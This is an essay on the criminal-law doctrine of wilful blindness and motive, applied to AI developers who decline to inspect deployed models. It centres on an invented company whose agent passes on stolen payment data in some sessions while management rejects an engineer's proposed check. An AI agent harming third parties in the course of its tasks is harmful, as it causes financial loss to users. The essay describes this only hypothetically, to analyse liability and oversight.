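# When AI developers refuse to inspect what their models do: how far the reason changes the blame

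## What does it mean for an AI developer to refuse to look?

Wilful blindness, also called wilful ignorance or deliberate ignorance, is a criminal law doctrine about people who suspect an incriminating fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. A court that applies it treats them as if they had known the fact, and can therefore convict them under statutes that require knowledge. English judges applied it to buyers of goods that looked stolen, and to innkeepers who stayed out of the back room where they believed guests were gambling. American judges have applied it to drug couriers and, later, to fraud, tax evasion and environmental crime.

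An AI developer that runs its model for the public can find out a good deal about what the model does, because the sessions usually pass through the developer's own computers. The developer refuses to inspect when it already suspects something unlawful, has a workable way to check, and chooses not to. Its reason may be to protect users' privacy, to save computing and staff costs, or to avoid information that would trigger a legal duty. Whether the reason should change the blame is disputed, and the dispute depends on some older distinctions in criminal law.

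### The four grades of guilty mind

Most serious crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many US states have drawn on, ranks guilty minds in four grades: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A man who carries a parcel of drugs across a border acts with purpose if he is trying to bring in drugs. He acts with knowledge if he is aware that the parcel holds drugs, even if he would rather it didn't. Simons, in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, says that knowledge usually requires awareness of a near certainty, and that the fact must also be true; the man cannot know that the parcel holds drugs if it doesn't. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it holds drugs; Simons's example is a carrier who puts the chance at twenty percent. He is negligent if the risk never occurs to him but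 would have occurred to a reasonable person.

A knowledge offence is a crime that a person can commit only if they know a specified fact. A familiar example is receiving goods "knowing them to be stolen". A person who is only reckless is not guilty of such a crime, so anyone who can foresee the charge has a motive to stay reckless by avoiding certainty.

### The courier and the two-part test

The leading American case on such a person is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), in which Judge Browning wrote for the majority of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell had driven a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. He testified that he did not know the drugs were there and, according to Husak and Callender's *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, that a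 stranger had paid him $100 to bring the car in. The jury had evidence for two possibilities. He may have known about the marijuana and lied, or his denial may have been true in a sense, because he knew about the compartment and knew of facts that pointed to marijuana but took care not to confirm it so that he could deny responsibility if officers found it.

If the jurors believed the second story and took "knowingly" to mean positive knowledge, they would have had to acquit. The trial judge instead told them they could convict if Jewell's ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The majority upheld the conviction. Browning argued that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than absolutely certain of. He also worried about the opposite rule,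 because many couriers could truthfully testify that they had no positive knowledge of their load.

Anthony Kennedy, then a judge of the same court and later a Supreme Court justice, dissented with three colleagues. He objected that the instruction did not require jurors to find that Jewell was aware of a high probability that the car held drugs. In his example, a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico may resolve to take it home unopened and still be innocent. He also objected that the instruction did not tell jurors that they could not convict Jewell if he actually believed there were no drugs in the car. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model instruction for trial judges, now includes both points. It requires jurors to find that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact in question and deliberately avoided learning the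 truth. They may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed otherwise, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

The Supreme Court adopted much the same formula in 2011 in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent dispute over a copied deep fryer, and applied it in a civil case. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Alito set out two requirements on which the federal appeals courts appeared to agree:

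1. The defendant must personally think it highly probable that a fact is true, whatever a reasonable person would have thought.
2. The defendant must also act deliberately to keep from finding out.

A reckless defendant, by contrast, merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of it but did not. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". Alito found that standard too weak because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and indifference requires no active effort to stay ignorant.

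That second requirement, deliberate avoidance, is hard to apply to a company. To avoid knowing, Jewell did little more than leave a compartment shut. Managers who turn down a concrete proposal to check have at least made a decision. A prosecutor would call that decision a deliberate action, and the defence would reply that the company simply carried on as before. The case law may not settle the matter, because Simons criticises the Court for glossing over real differences between the appeals courts. He reads at least one of them as not requiring proof of deliberate avoidance.

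### What looking would involve

Inspecting a deployed model usually starts with stored transcripts. For a chatbot, these record what the user typed and what the model answered. For an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a payment service, they also record each action and its result. A company can also run automated classifiers, programs that score every session for signs of a particular kind of misuse. Classifiers are fast, but they miss some misuse and flag some harmless sessions. Human reviewers can read a session and often settle what happened in it, but they are slow, and their review means that a stranger reads what the user may have thought was private. Aggregate statistics, which are counts and rates over many sessions, can show how large a problem is without identifying the sessions involved.

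Not every developer can monitor how people use its model. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a practitioner's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, distinguishes firms that only create a model from "operators", which also offer it through their own interface and can therefore monitor its use. A developer that publishes its model for others to run on their own machines may have no transcripts to inspect.

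A person who cannot check is not wilfully blind. Husak and Callender require that the means of learning the truth be "reliable, quick, and ordinary", and Simons likewise excludes anyone for whom finding out was impossible, though such a person may still be reckless for going ahead. But someone who cannot check now may have had a chance to find out earlier. Husak and Callender point out that a courier with no key to a locked suitcase could have questioned the person who handed it to him. A developer that keeps no transcripts is in a similar position, and we would want to know what it suspected when it decided not to keep them.

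The developer must also actually have the suspicion. A developer who never thought of the possibility is at worst negligent, even if checking would have been easy. Husak and Callender add that the suspicion must rest on good objective reasons, which excludes a paranoid person who ignores his own delusions. They also set a condition about motive, which other writers and some courts reject.

### An invented company

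In a hypothetical case, a company's agent runs 10 million sessions a day, shopping, booking and paying for users. Complaints suggest that in about 1 session in 20,000 the agent passes on stolen payment data, at a loss of $200 each time. An engineer proposes to check, but management declines and the agent keeps running.

If the complaints are a fair guide, that comes to 500 offending sessions and $100,000 in losses a day, or about $36.5 million a year. Suppose the relevant offence is knowingly passing on stolen payment data. Nobody at the company wants the agent to do this, so the prosecution can't prove purpose. Recklessness looks easy to prove, unless something justifies running the risk, but this offence requires knowledge or, as a substitute, wilful blindness.

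### Which fact must the company suspect?

The two-part test refers to "a fact", which here could be either that some of today's sessions pass on stolen data or that this particular session does.

Management can be almost certain that some sessions offend each day. If there are 10 million independent sessions a day and 1 in 20,000 offends, the probability of a day with no offending sessions is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000,000, or roughly e^−500, which is effectively zero. Even if the complaints overstate the problem a hundredfold, leaving an average of five bad sessions a day, the chance of a clean day is below 1 percent. But the probability that any given session offends is only 0.005 percent. Adding sessions makes it more certain that some will offend without changing the probability for any given one.

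Courts have faced this problem in civil suits against online businesses. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller argued that eBay was contributing to trademark infringement because it knew that sellers were offering counterfeit Tiffany goods on its site. The federal appeals court in New York held that eBay's general knowledge of the counterfeiting was not enough, and that Tiffany had to show that eBay knew of particular infringing listings. The court added that a service with reason to suspect its users of infringement may not deliberately avoid learning of the particular transactions, but it found that eBay had not done this.

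The same court took a similar approach in *Viacom v. YouTube* in 2012. The case depended on a safe harbour in US copyright law, which protects sites that host users' material if, among other conditions, they remove infringing items once they know of them. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the knowledge must be of specific infringing activity, because otherwise a site would have to search for infringements, and the statute expressly does not require it to monitor its service. The court nevertheless accepted that wilful blindness could, in a suitable case, count as knowledge of specific infringements.

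*Twitter v. Taamneh* arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for knowingly letting ISIS recruit and raise funds on their platforms, according to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The plaintiffs did not allege that the gunman had used those services, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's summary says they could not be liable for aiding and abetting unless they had knowingly assisted the specific attack.

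Later decisions have, if anything, made liability harder to establish. In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers, although it had little doubt that some dealers sold guns unlawfully and that the makers knew it. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Court ruled for an internet provider that had received 163,148 notices in about two years, each tying a particular connection to copyright infringement. The notices gave the provider much more specific knowledge than eBay's general awareness. The majority held that contributory copyright liability requires a provider to induce infringement or offer a service tailored to it, and that knowledge alone is not enough. Proving wilful blindness therefore doesn't help a plaintiff in such a case, because it only substitutes for knowledge. Ochoa predicts that defendants in trademark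 cases will now try to use the ruling too, which would challenge *Tiffany*.

Applied directly to the invented company, these cases favour it. Management knows in general that the agent passes on stolen data, as eBay knew about counterfeits, but would not "know" of any one session. But the cases also show that refusing to inspect keeps management from turning general knowledge into specific knowledge. Inspection can take two steps. Suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of offending sessions and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. On an average day it flags 495 offending sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones, so a flagged session is still less than 5 percent likely to be an offending one. Someone has to read the flagged sessions before anyone at the company knows much about a particular one. Management could refuse to run the classifier, or run it and refuse to have the flagged sessions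 read. The qualification in *Tiffany* addresses exactly this way of avoiding specific knowledge.

The comparison with the online cases may also be the wrong one, because those cases were about liability for wrongs that other people committed. Requiring specific knowledge keeps a business from being liable for everything its customers do. In the invented offence, however, the company's own agent passes on the data. A better comparison may be with couriers. Husak and Callender imagine a foreigner who pays two tourists to carry one suitcase each and assures them that one is empty. The other turns out to hold drugs. Each tourist thinks the chance that he has the drugs is no more than a half, and adding a third tourist with another empty suitcase lowers it to a third. Husak and Callender think the tourists are wilfully ignorant in every version, and conclude that a well-founded suspicion is enough,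 without the high probability that courts require. They concede that there must be some lower limit, and 1 in 20,000 is presumably below it.

But the company is like a single courier carrying all 20,000 suitcases, not one tourist among 20,000. One suitcase is full of drugs, and the courier makes the trip 500 times a day. It would be strange to say that he does not know he is carrying drugs just because he cannot tell which suitcase they are in. The company's liability therefore depends a good deal on how the offence is framed. If each transfer is a separate crime that requires knowledge of that transfer, the company is reckless about each of 500 crimes a day but knows of none of them. If the crime is a course of conduct, management already believes the relevant fact is highly probable and has declined to confirm it, so the prosecution can meet the first half of the two-part test with little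 trouble.

### The guilty act

A prosecutor would also have to prove a guilty act, which is hard to do against an AI developer. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers an agent that commits a crime its user never asked for. The developer's act was coding the agent, and Krook finds no criminal intent behind it because the developer did not foresee the misbehaviour. The agent cannot be guilty either, because it has no legal personhood. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap. The argument from lack of foresight is persuasive for the first such incident, but much less so after weeks of complaints.

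Just Security's guide distinguishes primary liability, for one's own crime, from secondary liability, for helping with someone else's. Secondary liability generally requires an intention that the crime succeed, so a general-purpose service that criminals happen to use faces little risk. The guide also rates developers' present risk of primary liability as low, noting that a jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the Pinto's fuel tank and that prosecutors declined to charge the company whose self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest thing to a contrary precedent is the conviction of Marjorie Knoller, a dog owner who ignored repeated warnings and about 30 incidents before her dogs killed a neighbour. By analogy, a developer could face liability if it kept receiving credible warnings of specific, imminent and serious harm and chose not to adopt feasible safeguards.

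A corporation can be guilty of crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. According to the guide, prosecutors will probably try to extend this rule to AI agents. The guide leaves open when an agent's act would fall within the scope of its "employment". The example of the invented company assumes that a court would count the agent's transfers as the company's own acts, so only the company's state of mind is in dispute.

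## Does the law ask why someone avoided finding out?

The two-part test in *Global-Tech* does not include the defendant's reason for avoiding the truth. A company meets the test whether it stays ignorant to save money or to have a defense at trial, provided that it thinks the fact highly probable and deliberately avoids learning it. Yet the justices relied on the executive's reason when they applied the test, and the federal appeals courts have disagreed for decades about whether prosecutors must prove a motive.

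### The copied fryer

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the French manufacturer SEB obtained a US patent in 1991 for a deep fryer with a "cool-touch" plastic shell. In 1997 the American firm Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for sale in Hong Kong. Pentalpha then hired an American patent attorney to check whether it was free to sell its fryer, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's. He missed SEB's patent and wrote that the product infringed none of the patents he had found.

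SEB sued Sunbeam in 1998 and later sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The Supreme Court held that an inducer must know that the acts it encourages infringe a patent. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before it heard about the Sunbeam suit, but eight of the nine justices thought a jury could find it wilfully blind. In a passage Simons quotes, they could not "fathom" why Pentalpha's chief executive would have withheld the information, except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability" in case someone later accused the company of infringement.

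Motive was therefore evidence of deliberate avoidance, but SEB did not have to prove a motive. On that approach, a prosecutor can prove avoidance in other ways, such as with minutes of a meeting at which managers rejected a proposed check. If motive is an element of wilful blindness, the minutes are not enough unless they also help to show why the managers rejected it.

Justice Kennedy, who had dissented in *Jewell* 35 years earlier, was the lone dissenter. He agreed that an inducer must know of the infringement, but wrote that "[w]illful blindness is not knowledge". Someone may think it highly probable that a device infringes and still conclude that it does not, and such a person cannot be said to know otherwise. Kennedy also objected that the majority seemed to endorse the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge, in a civil case where criminal defence lawyers had not been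 heard. *The Supreme Court’s Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Walsh 2011) connects the dissent to Kennedy's argument in *Jewell* that judges may not replace knowledge with another state of mind, even if they think the two equally blameworthy. If Kennedy is right, the motive for not looking is irrelevant, because someone who avoids finding out still does not know, however bad their reason.

### Must the defendant want a defence?

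The motive requirement also goes back to Kennedy. In a 1977 drug case he wrote, again in dissent, that a wilful blindness instruction was proper only if the defendant had contrived to stay ignorant "in order to have a defense". Several later panels of his court, the Ninth Circuit, adopted the phrase, and three other circuits (federal appeals courts) followed. The Ninth Circuit then rejected the requirement in *United States v. Heredia* (2007).

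Carmen Heredia was driving an aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson, with her mother, her two children and another aunt, when she reached a Border Patrol checkpoint. One agent noticed a strong smell of perfume, and a second found 349.2 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, surrounded by dryer sheets. Heredia had smelled detergent before setting out and had not believed her aunt's explanation that she had spilled fabric softener. She admitted suspecting drugs, because her mother was nervous and had a lot of cash but no job. But she testified that she became suspicious only after the last exit before the checkpoint, by which point, she said, it was too dangerous to pull over.

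Her lawyers argued that without a motive requirement the law would punish people who fail to investigate because it is unsafe or impractical. Judge Kozinski, writing for ten of the fifteen judges, replied that the word "deliberately" already protects them, because a decision influenced by "coercion, exigent circumstances or lack of meaningful choice" is not deliberate. He refused to excuse innocent motives in general. In his view, the doctrine covers people who have enough information to count as knowing, and their reason for skipping the final check doesn't change how much information they have.

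If information were all that mattered, as this last argument assumes, danger would not excuse a driver who cannot safely stop either, because she has the same information as one who can. Judge Kleinfeld, who agreed with upholding Heredia's conviction but not with the majority's reasoning, thought the two positions seemed to contradict each other. He wanted juries to find a third element, that the defendant stayed ignorant to avoid criminal responsibility. He wrote that nothing prevents FedEx from opening packages, or bus companies from searching the bags of suspicious-looking passengers. They hold back "to save time, or money, or offense to customers", and the majority's rule would apparently make them felons. Kleinfeld also relied on the English treatise writer Glanville Williams, who thought a finding of wilful blindness required in effect that the defendant "intended to cheat the administration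 of justice".

Kozinski answered the FedEx example without conceding that motive matters. If a tiny share of tens of thousands of packages contain contraband, it is still not highly probable that any particular package does. But a carrier that does nothing about a package leaking white powder may be liable, whatever its reasons. On this view, the low probability for each package protects the carrier, and the same point is the invented company's best argument about each session.

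### Where the circuits stand now

In the comment on its model instruction, the Ninth Circuit still tells trial judges that the government need not prove that the defendant wanted a defence against prosecution. In 2007, Kozinski listed the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits as requiring this proof, while Simons lists the First, citing a 2008 decision, and the Eleventh. Simons adds that the differences between circuits seem to have narrowed in more recent cases, perhaps because of *Global-Tech*.

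Recent decisions from the Eighth and Tenth Circuits support him. In *United States v. Burns*, a 2021 fraud case excerpted by FindLaw, the Eighth Circuit used the two-part test from *Global-Tech* without mentioning motive. In *United States v. Jeffrey Bailey* (2025), a methamphetamine dealer paid Bailey to drive her from South Dakota to Arizona and told him it was best not to ask questions. The Eighth Circuit upheld the wilful blindness instruction because the evidence showed that he either knew about the drugs or "deliberately failed to inquire".

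The Tenth Circuit used to describe wilful blindness as avoiding knowledge "in order to have a defense at trial", as it did in *United States v. Baz*. In *United States v. Lin* (2025), about a worker at an illegal marijuana farm, the court required only "deliberate acts to avoid actual knowledge". The trial judge in *United States v. Cline* (2025) used only the first half of the old formula, telling jurors that they could infer knowledge if the defendant "purposely contrived to avoid learning all the facts", and the Tenth Circuit affirmed the fraud convictions. These cases don't amount to a formal change in the law. *Bailey* and *Lin* are unpublished decisions, and the *Lin* panel quoted one of the cases that Kozinski had listed as requiring the motive, so a defendant in the Tenth Circuit could still ask the court to require it.

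The Eleventh Circuit still holds, at least on paper, that a defendant must have avoided the facts "in order to have a defense", and it repeated this in *United States v. Purvis* (2026). The defendant, a businessman, had obtained a $499,900 pandemic relief loan meant for working capital and spent about $235,000 of it on gambling and gambling debts. A former colleague had filled in the application. The businessman opened and signed the loan agreement in 32 seconds, and said he did not recall reading the restrictions. The judges treated his haste and his reliance on the colleague as evidence that he had avoided the facts on purpose. They pointed to nothing that separately showed he wanted a defence, and he may have signed quickly just because he was impatient. If judges are willing to infer the motive from the avoidance, the requirement protects defendants much less than its wording suggests.

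### Is it enough not to ask?

The courts also disagree about what counts as avoidance. Simons reads *Global-Tech* as seeming to require affirmative steps, such as destroying documents or telling someone else not to inquire. Similarly, a Minnesota statute on environmental crime lets prosecutors establish knowledge by showing that a person took "affirmative steps" to shield himself from relevant information.

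The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, has accepted less. In 2006 it recognised "purely psychological avoidance", in which a person cuts off normal curiosity "by an effort of will". The judges admitted that this is hard to tell apart from a simple lack of curiosity, which is not a crime. A 2015 panel was sceptical of the whole idea, but allowed that failing to ask questions might count where it amounts to "a violation of duty". More recently, in a Medicare fraud case excerpted by law.co, the court upheld an instruction under which jurors had to find that the head of a medical practice "took deliberate action to avoid learning" about false claims.

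Other courts apply their tests less strictly than they state them. The Tenth Circuit required "deliberate acts" in *Lin*, but the conduct it cited was Lin's packing of marijuana into a van disguised as an Amazon delivery vehicle. That shows he took part in the scheme and had good reason to be suspicious, but it isn't an act of avoiding knowledge. Even Pentalpha's avoidance consisted largely of failing to tell its attorney something, although it did hire him and have him search.

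The choice of reading matters a great deal to a company that never builds a monitor. If a company switched off an existing log, or ordered staff to leave flagged sessions unread, a prosecutor could point to an active step. A company with no log and no classifier has nothing to switch off, so on the strict reading it might escape liability, which would perversely reward having the least oversight. On the Seventh Circuit's broader reading, the prosecution could rely on a decision not to build a monitor, but would have to prove that somebody suspected the problem and made that decision. The engineer's rejected proposal would help to prove both. If nobody had proposed anything, jurors would have to distinguish avoidance from inattention, and the company would have a good chance of acquittal.

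Simons is troubled that merely deciding not to ask could satisfy the avoidance requirement, but he notes that the defendant must almost always have also done something else, such as carrying the package. For the invented company, the other act would be continuing to run the agent.

### A rule without avoidance

Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. His reason for not finding out is irrelevant. Courts, including the Supreme Court, have called this the Code's version of wilful blindness. Simons considers that highly misleading, because the section does not require that the person chose not to inquire. Someone who tried hard to find out and failed would still count as knowing if he remained aware of a high probability and went ahead.

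The drafters did not define "high probability". Simons argues that they must have meant more than 50 percent, because the Code treats awareness of a merely "substantial" risk as recklessness. The official commentary also describes the Code's rule as narrower than an Ohio statute under which it is enough that a fact is "probable".

Under this rule, the result for the invented company depends on which fact management must have known, and its refusal to inspect makes no difference. Management already knows that some sessions each day pass on stolen data, but it doesn't know which ones.

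### England and Germany

The leading English statement comes from *Westminster City Council v. Croyalgrange* (1986), in which a council prosecuted a landlord company and its director over premises that a tenant was using as an unlicensed sex establishment. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the prosecution had to prove the defendants knew there was no licence. But Lord Bridge added that a court may find that a defendant knew if he deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious, or if he suspected the truth and did not inquire because he did not want his suspicion confirmed. This test falls between the two American positions on motive. Its second half requires that the defendant wished not to know, but he could have wished this for any reason and need not have been thinking about a trial.

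German law deals with many such cases without a doctrine of wilful blindness. Most serious offences require intent, and its weakest form, *dolus eventualis*, is usually enough. German courts find it where a person recognises that a harmful result or an incriminating fact is a real possibility and accepts it, even reluctantly. Someone who seriously trusts that all will be well is at most negligent. A dealer who buys goods he thinks may well be stolen can be convicted of receiving stolen goods, even if he was not certain and did not avoid finding out. German law has the gap that wilful blindness fills in American law only where a statute requires certain knowledge.

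### The company's three reasons

If the offence is a course of conduct, management already thinks the relevant fact highly probable. If turning down the engineer's proposal also counts as deliberate avoidance, the company's reason would make almost no difference in the Ninth Circuit. Privacy might help the company if a law forbade it to read the sessions, since it would arguably have had no meaningful choice. Cost might help if the company could not pay for the check, but not if it preferred to spend the money elsewhere. The prosecution would not have to prove that the company wished to avoid legal notice, but evidence of that wish would make the avoidance easier to prove, as it did against Pentalpha.

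In the Eleventh Circuit the reason could decide the case. If a company refused to inspect its model's behaviour only to protect its users, or only to save staff time, it was not trying to give itself a defence, so the prosecution would have to prove actual knowledge. Wanting to avoid legal notice is much closer to the motive the rule describes, though not always the same. Managers may fear having to report a confirmed incident to a regulator and never think about prosecution. Read literally, the rule would not cover them, but after *Purvis* a jury might well be allowed to infer that they also wanted a defence.

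The English formula clearly covers a company that refuses to inspect its models to avoid legal notice, since that company does not want its suspicion confirmed. A company that refuses because of privacy or cost might welcome the answer if it could get it free and without reading anyone's messages, so the formula fits it less clearly. A prosecutor would do better to argue that such a company had shut its eyes to the obvious.

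Under the Model Penal Code, none of the three reasons matters, because the refusal itself doesn't matter. In Germany, the reason would be evidence of whether management had accepted the thefts or trusted that they were not happening. With an expected 500 offending sessions a day and the agent still running, it is hard to see how management could claim such trust, whatever its reason for not looking.

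## When is refusing to look as blameworthy as knowing?

Courts convict wilfully blind people of offences that require knowledge on the ground that they deserve as much blame as people who know. Judge Browning gave this rationale, called the equal-culpability thesis, in *Jewell*, and the Supreme Court repeated it in *Global-Tech*. If the thesis holds for everyone who refuses to look, courts don't need to ask why a particular person refused, but if it holds only for some people, they need a way to tell which ones.

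### The thesis as courts use it

Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, imagines the chief executive of CarCo, who suspects that middle managers are doctoring emissions tests to hide illegal levels of carbon dioxide. His advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, and orders them never to mention the matter again. The tests are in fact fraudulent. If prosecutors charged him with aiding the fraud, a crime that requires knowledge, having only suspected it would be no defence.

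The chief executive is wilfully ignorant in what Sarch, a legal philosopher, calls the basic sense, because he has serious suspicions and deliberately passes up reasonable ways to find out more. This sense applies whatever his reasons for not looking.

Whether a wilfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one depends on which knowing person we compare him with. Sarch rejects a comparison with just any knowing offender. A secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud may know what she is doing and still deserve little blame. If she set the standard, a slightly careless accountant could be treated as knowing about a client's fraud. Sarch therefore compares the defendant with a hypothetical twin who does the same thing in the same circumstances but knows the incriminating fact. According to the unrestricted thesis, a person who is wilfully ignorant in the basic sense is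 always at least as culpable as this twin. Sarch thinks most federal appeals courts accept this thesis, because they do not require a bad motive for not looking.

Other things being equal, the more confident someone is that an incriminating fact is true, the more blame they deserve for going ahead. This is a problem for the thesis, because the wilfully blind person is less confident than the twin who knows. If the two are equally blameworthy, something about the refusal to look must make up the difference. Simons therefore calls wilful blindness "recklessness plus". He compares it with the American rule that an extremely reckless killing can be murder even if the killer neither wanted the death nor knew it would happen.

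Sarch (2017), in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, argues that refusing to look is sometimes less blameworthy than knowing. In one example, Patty agrees to transport a crate for her adult son. She suspects that it holds something illegal, but the two have only recently repaired their relationship, and she fears that inspecting the crate would damage it again. She takes the crate without looking, and it turns out to hold contraband. A second mother, otherwise in the same position, knows what is in the crate and takes it anyway. Patty may have been wrong to take the risk, but she seems less blameworthy than the second mother, particularly if we suppose, as Sarch suggests, that she would have refused to help if she had been certain the contents were illegal.

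A defender of the unrestricted thesis could reply that Patty isn't wilfully ignorant, because she wants peace with her son and accepts ignorance only as a side effect. Sarch answers that she aims at ignorance as a means to peace. A man who kills his uncle for the inheritance likewise kills him on purpose.

In another of Sarch's examples, which Simons summarises, a drug manufacturer suspects that its product may harm a few patients. It declines to study the risk because the delay would deprive many other patients of an immediate and substantial benefit. Even if that decision is wrong, it is "nearly justified", and selling the drug on that basis is not as bad as selling it knowing that some patients will suffer severe harm. Patty and the manufacturer both had some justification for not looking, whereas the head of CarCo's only reason was the new headquarters. If either example is convincing,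 the unrestricted thesis is false, and courts that rely on it will sometimes punish people more than they deserve.

### The duty to inquire

Sarch's own version of the thesis covers fewer people. It holds that a wilfully ignorant person is at least as culpable as an otherwise identical person who acts knowingly if the ignorance "involves a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself" (quoted in Webster 2021, *How to theorise about the criminal law*).

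This duty to inquire arises when someone plans to do something, believes that it carries a substantial and unjustified risk of harm or illegality, and could reasonably check. Someone with no suspicion has no such duty, so ordinary carelessness does not breach it. Sarch gives the example of Brad, who plans to burn down a building that may have someone inside. Brad can't avoid the duty by telling himself that he won't decide until the last moment, because delaying the decision would just be part of his plan. Laura has to burn down a building to stop a fire that is spreading towards a town, and checking the building would leave less time to warn the authorities. Her risk is justified, so Sarch would say that the duty never arises. When the duty does arise, failing to check counts against a person, but other considerations may outweigh it.

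Agule, in *Review of Alexander Sarch’s Criminally Ignorant*, uses Jewell to explain how a breach of this duty is supposed to make a reckless person as blameworthy as a knowing one. Before offering the car, the stranger had tried to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend, and the friend wanted no part in the arrangement. Jewell gave the car a cursory look and reasoned that if he had found nothing, customs officers wouldn't either. On Sarch's theory, he committed two wrongs, first by failing to investigate the risk properly and then by driving across the border aware that he might be carrying contraband. Both wrongs show too little regard for the interests drug laws protect, and they are closely connected, so a court may assess them together.

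Suppose, on an invented scale, that knowingly carrying drugs deserves 10 units of blame and recklessly carrying them deserves 6. For a reckless carrier to be as blameworthy as a knowing one, the failure to check must add at least 4. It might if the check was easy and there was no good reason to avoid it. Patty's failure might add only 1, for a total of 7. The blame must also be of the right type. Sarch notes that a court could not make up the shortfall in a drug case with the defendant's cheating on taxes or on a spouse, however bad that was.

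Agule adds that Sarch asks how little a person must care about other people's interests to commit the whole combination of wrongs, rather than literally scoring each wrong and adding up the scores. Someone who declines to check and then goes ahead has missed two chances to avoid the harm, and that takes more disregard than missing one.

Agule objects that this reasoning would also cover reckless people who never avoided finding anything out. In his variation, Jewell picks up the car in Ensenada, more than 100 kilometres from the border, and anything in it is hidden too well for him to find. During the drive of nearly two hours, he thinks several times that the car probably holds contraband, but keeps driving. Because he passes up many chances to stop, his recklessness might also add up to as much blame as knowledge deserves. Agule accepts that such a driver could be as blameworthy as some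 people who know, but thinks that convicting him of a crime that requires knowledge would go too far.

Sarch already accepts part of this, since he would treat people who repeatedly and recklessly keep themselves ignorant as if they knew. But Agule's driver does nothing to keep himself ignorant. The example is a serious problem for the idea that equal blame is enough to justify treating someone as if they knew. It is much less of a problem for the claim about blame itself, because a bad enough failure to check could still make a reckless person as culpable as a knowing one.

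### Why Sarch leaves motive out

Patty's case seems to show that motives matter, and Webster notes that Sarch used to think they did. Sarch now distinguishes moral blame from criminal culpability, which he regards as a simplified version of moral blame. Criminal culpability depends on how little regard an act shows for the interests the law protects. A thief is guilty of the same theft whether he stole out of hatred or to pay for his child's school, although a judge may consider the motive at sentencing. Legislators generally define crimes in broad terms that leave out motives, and Sarch thinks culpability at the guilt stage of a trial should leave them out too.

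This is one reason Sarch rejects the rule, which Husak and Callender defend, that a wilfully blind person must have wanted to avoid blame or liability. People also avoid the truth for money. He cites a tax case in which the court found the defendant wilfully blind "for the purpose of getting and keeping clients".

If motives are irrelevant, Patty can be judged less harshly only on some other ground. On Sarch's theory, that ground must be a legally recognised reason against checking, which would make her breach of duty less serious. His 2017 article left open whether she must have acted on that reason, and Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, thinks she need not have. But it isn't obvious that the law recognises a mother's wish to keep the peace as a reason for not opening a suspicious crate. If it doesn't, Patty may be less morally blameworthy than the twin but just as culpable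 in Sarch's legal sense.

Webster doubts that culpability can be separated from motive so neatly. Sentencing is a large part of criminal law, and if sentences should be proportionate to culpability, it is odd for motives to affect the sentence but not the culpability. Blame doesn't have to be measured in broad terms just because legislators may have good reasons to define crimes broadly. Webster also points out that Sarch relies on the similarity between criminal culpability and moral blame to justify the doctrine, and leaving out motives makes the two less similar.

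Webster's argument does not show that juries should consider motive, because a legal system may have practical reasons for leaving it to the sentencing judge. But that arrangement is hard on a defendant like Jewell. As far as Agule can tell, the statute under which the court convicted him has no counterpart for carrying drugs recklessly. A jury that does not treat Jewell's blindness as knowledge must therefore acquit him, so a motive that counts only at sentencing cannot affect whether the jury convicts him.

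### Would they have gone ahead anyway?

Some writers ask what the person would have done with the answer, rather than how serious the failure to check was. *Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) begins with criminal defence lawyers, who rarely ask their clients "Did you do it?" They ask narrow questions about the evidence, and cut off a client who seems too eager to confess so that they can later deny having known.

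Luban distinguishes foxes from ostriches. A fox has already decided to do wrong and arranges to stay ignorant only to have a defence. Since he would have done the same thing knowingly, Luban considers him as culpable as any other wilful wrongdoer. An ostrich hides from a truth she does not want to face, and her culpability depends on whether she would have stopped if forced to face it. The law professor Alan Michaels had proposed a similar test a year earlier and called the state of mind it identifies "acceptance".

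This counterfactual test has some appeal, because if someone would have gone ahead anyway, their ignorance made no difference to what they did. It also gives a plausible result for Patty, assuming she would have refused to help if she had been certain. Simons himself has offered the test as one rationale for treating wilful blindness as knowledge.

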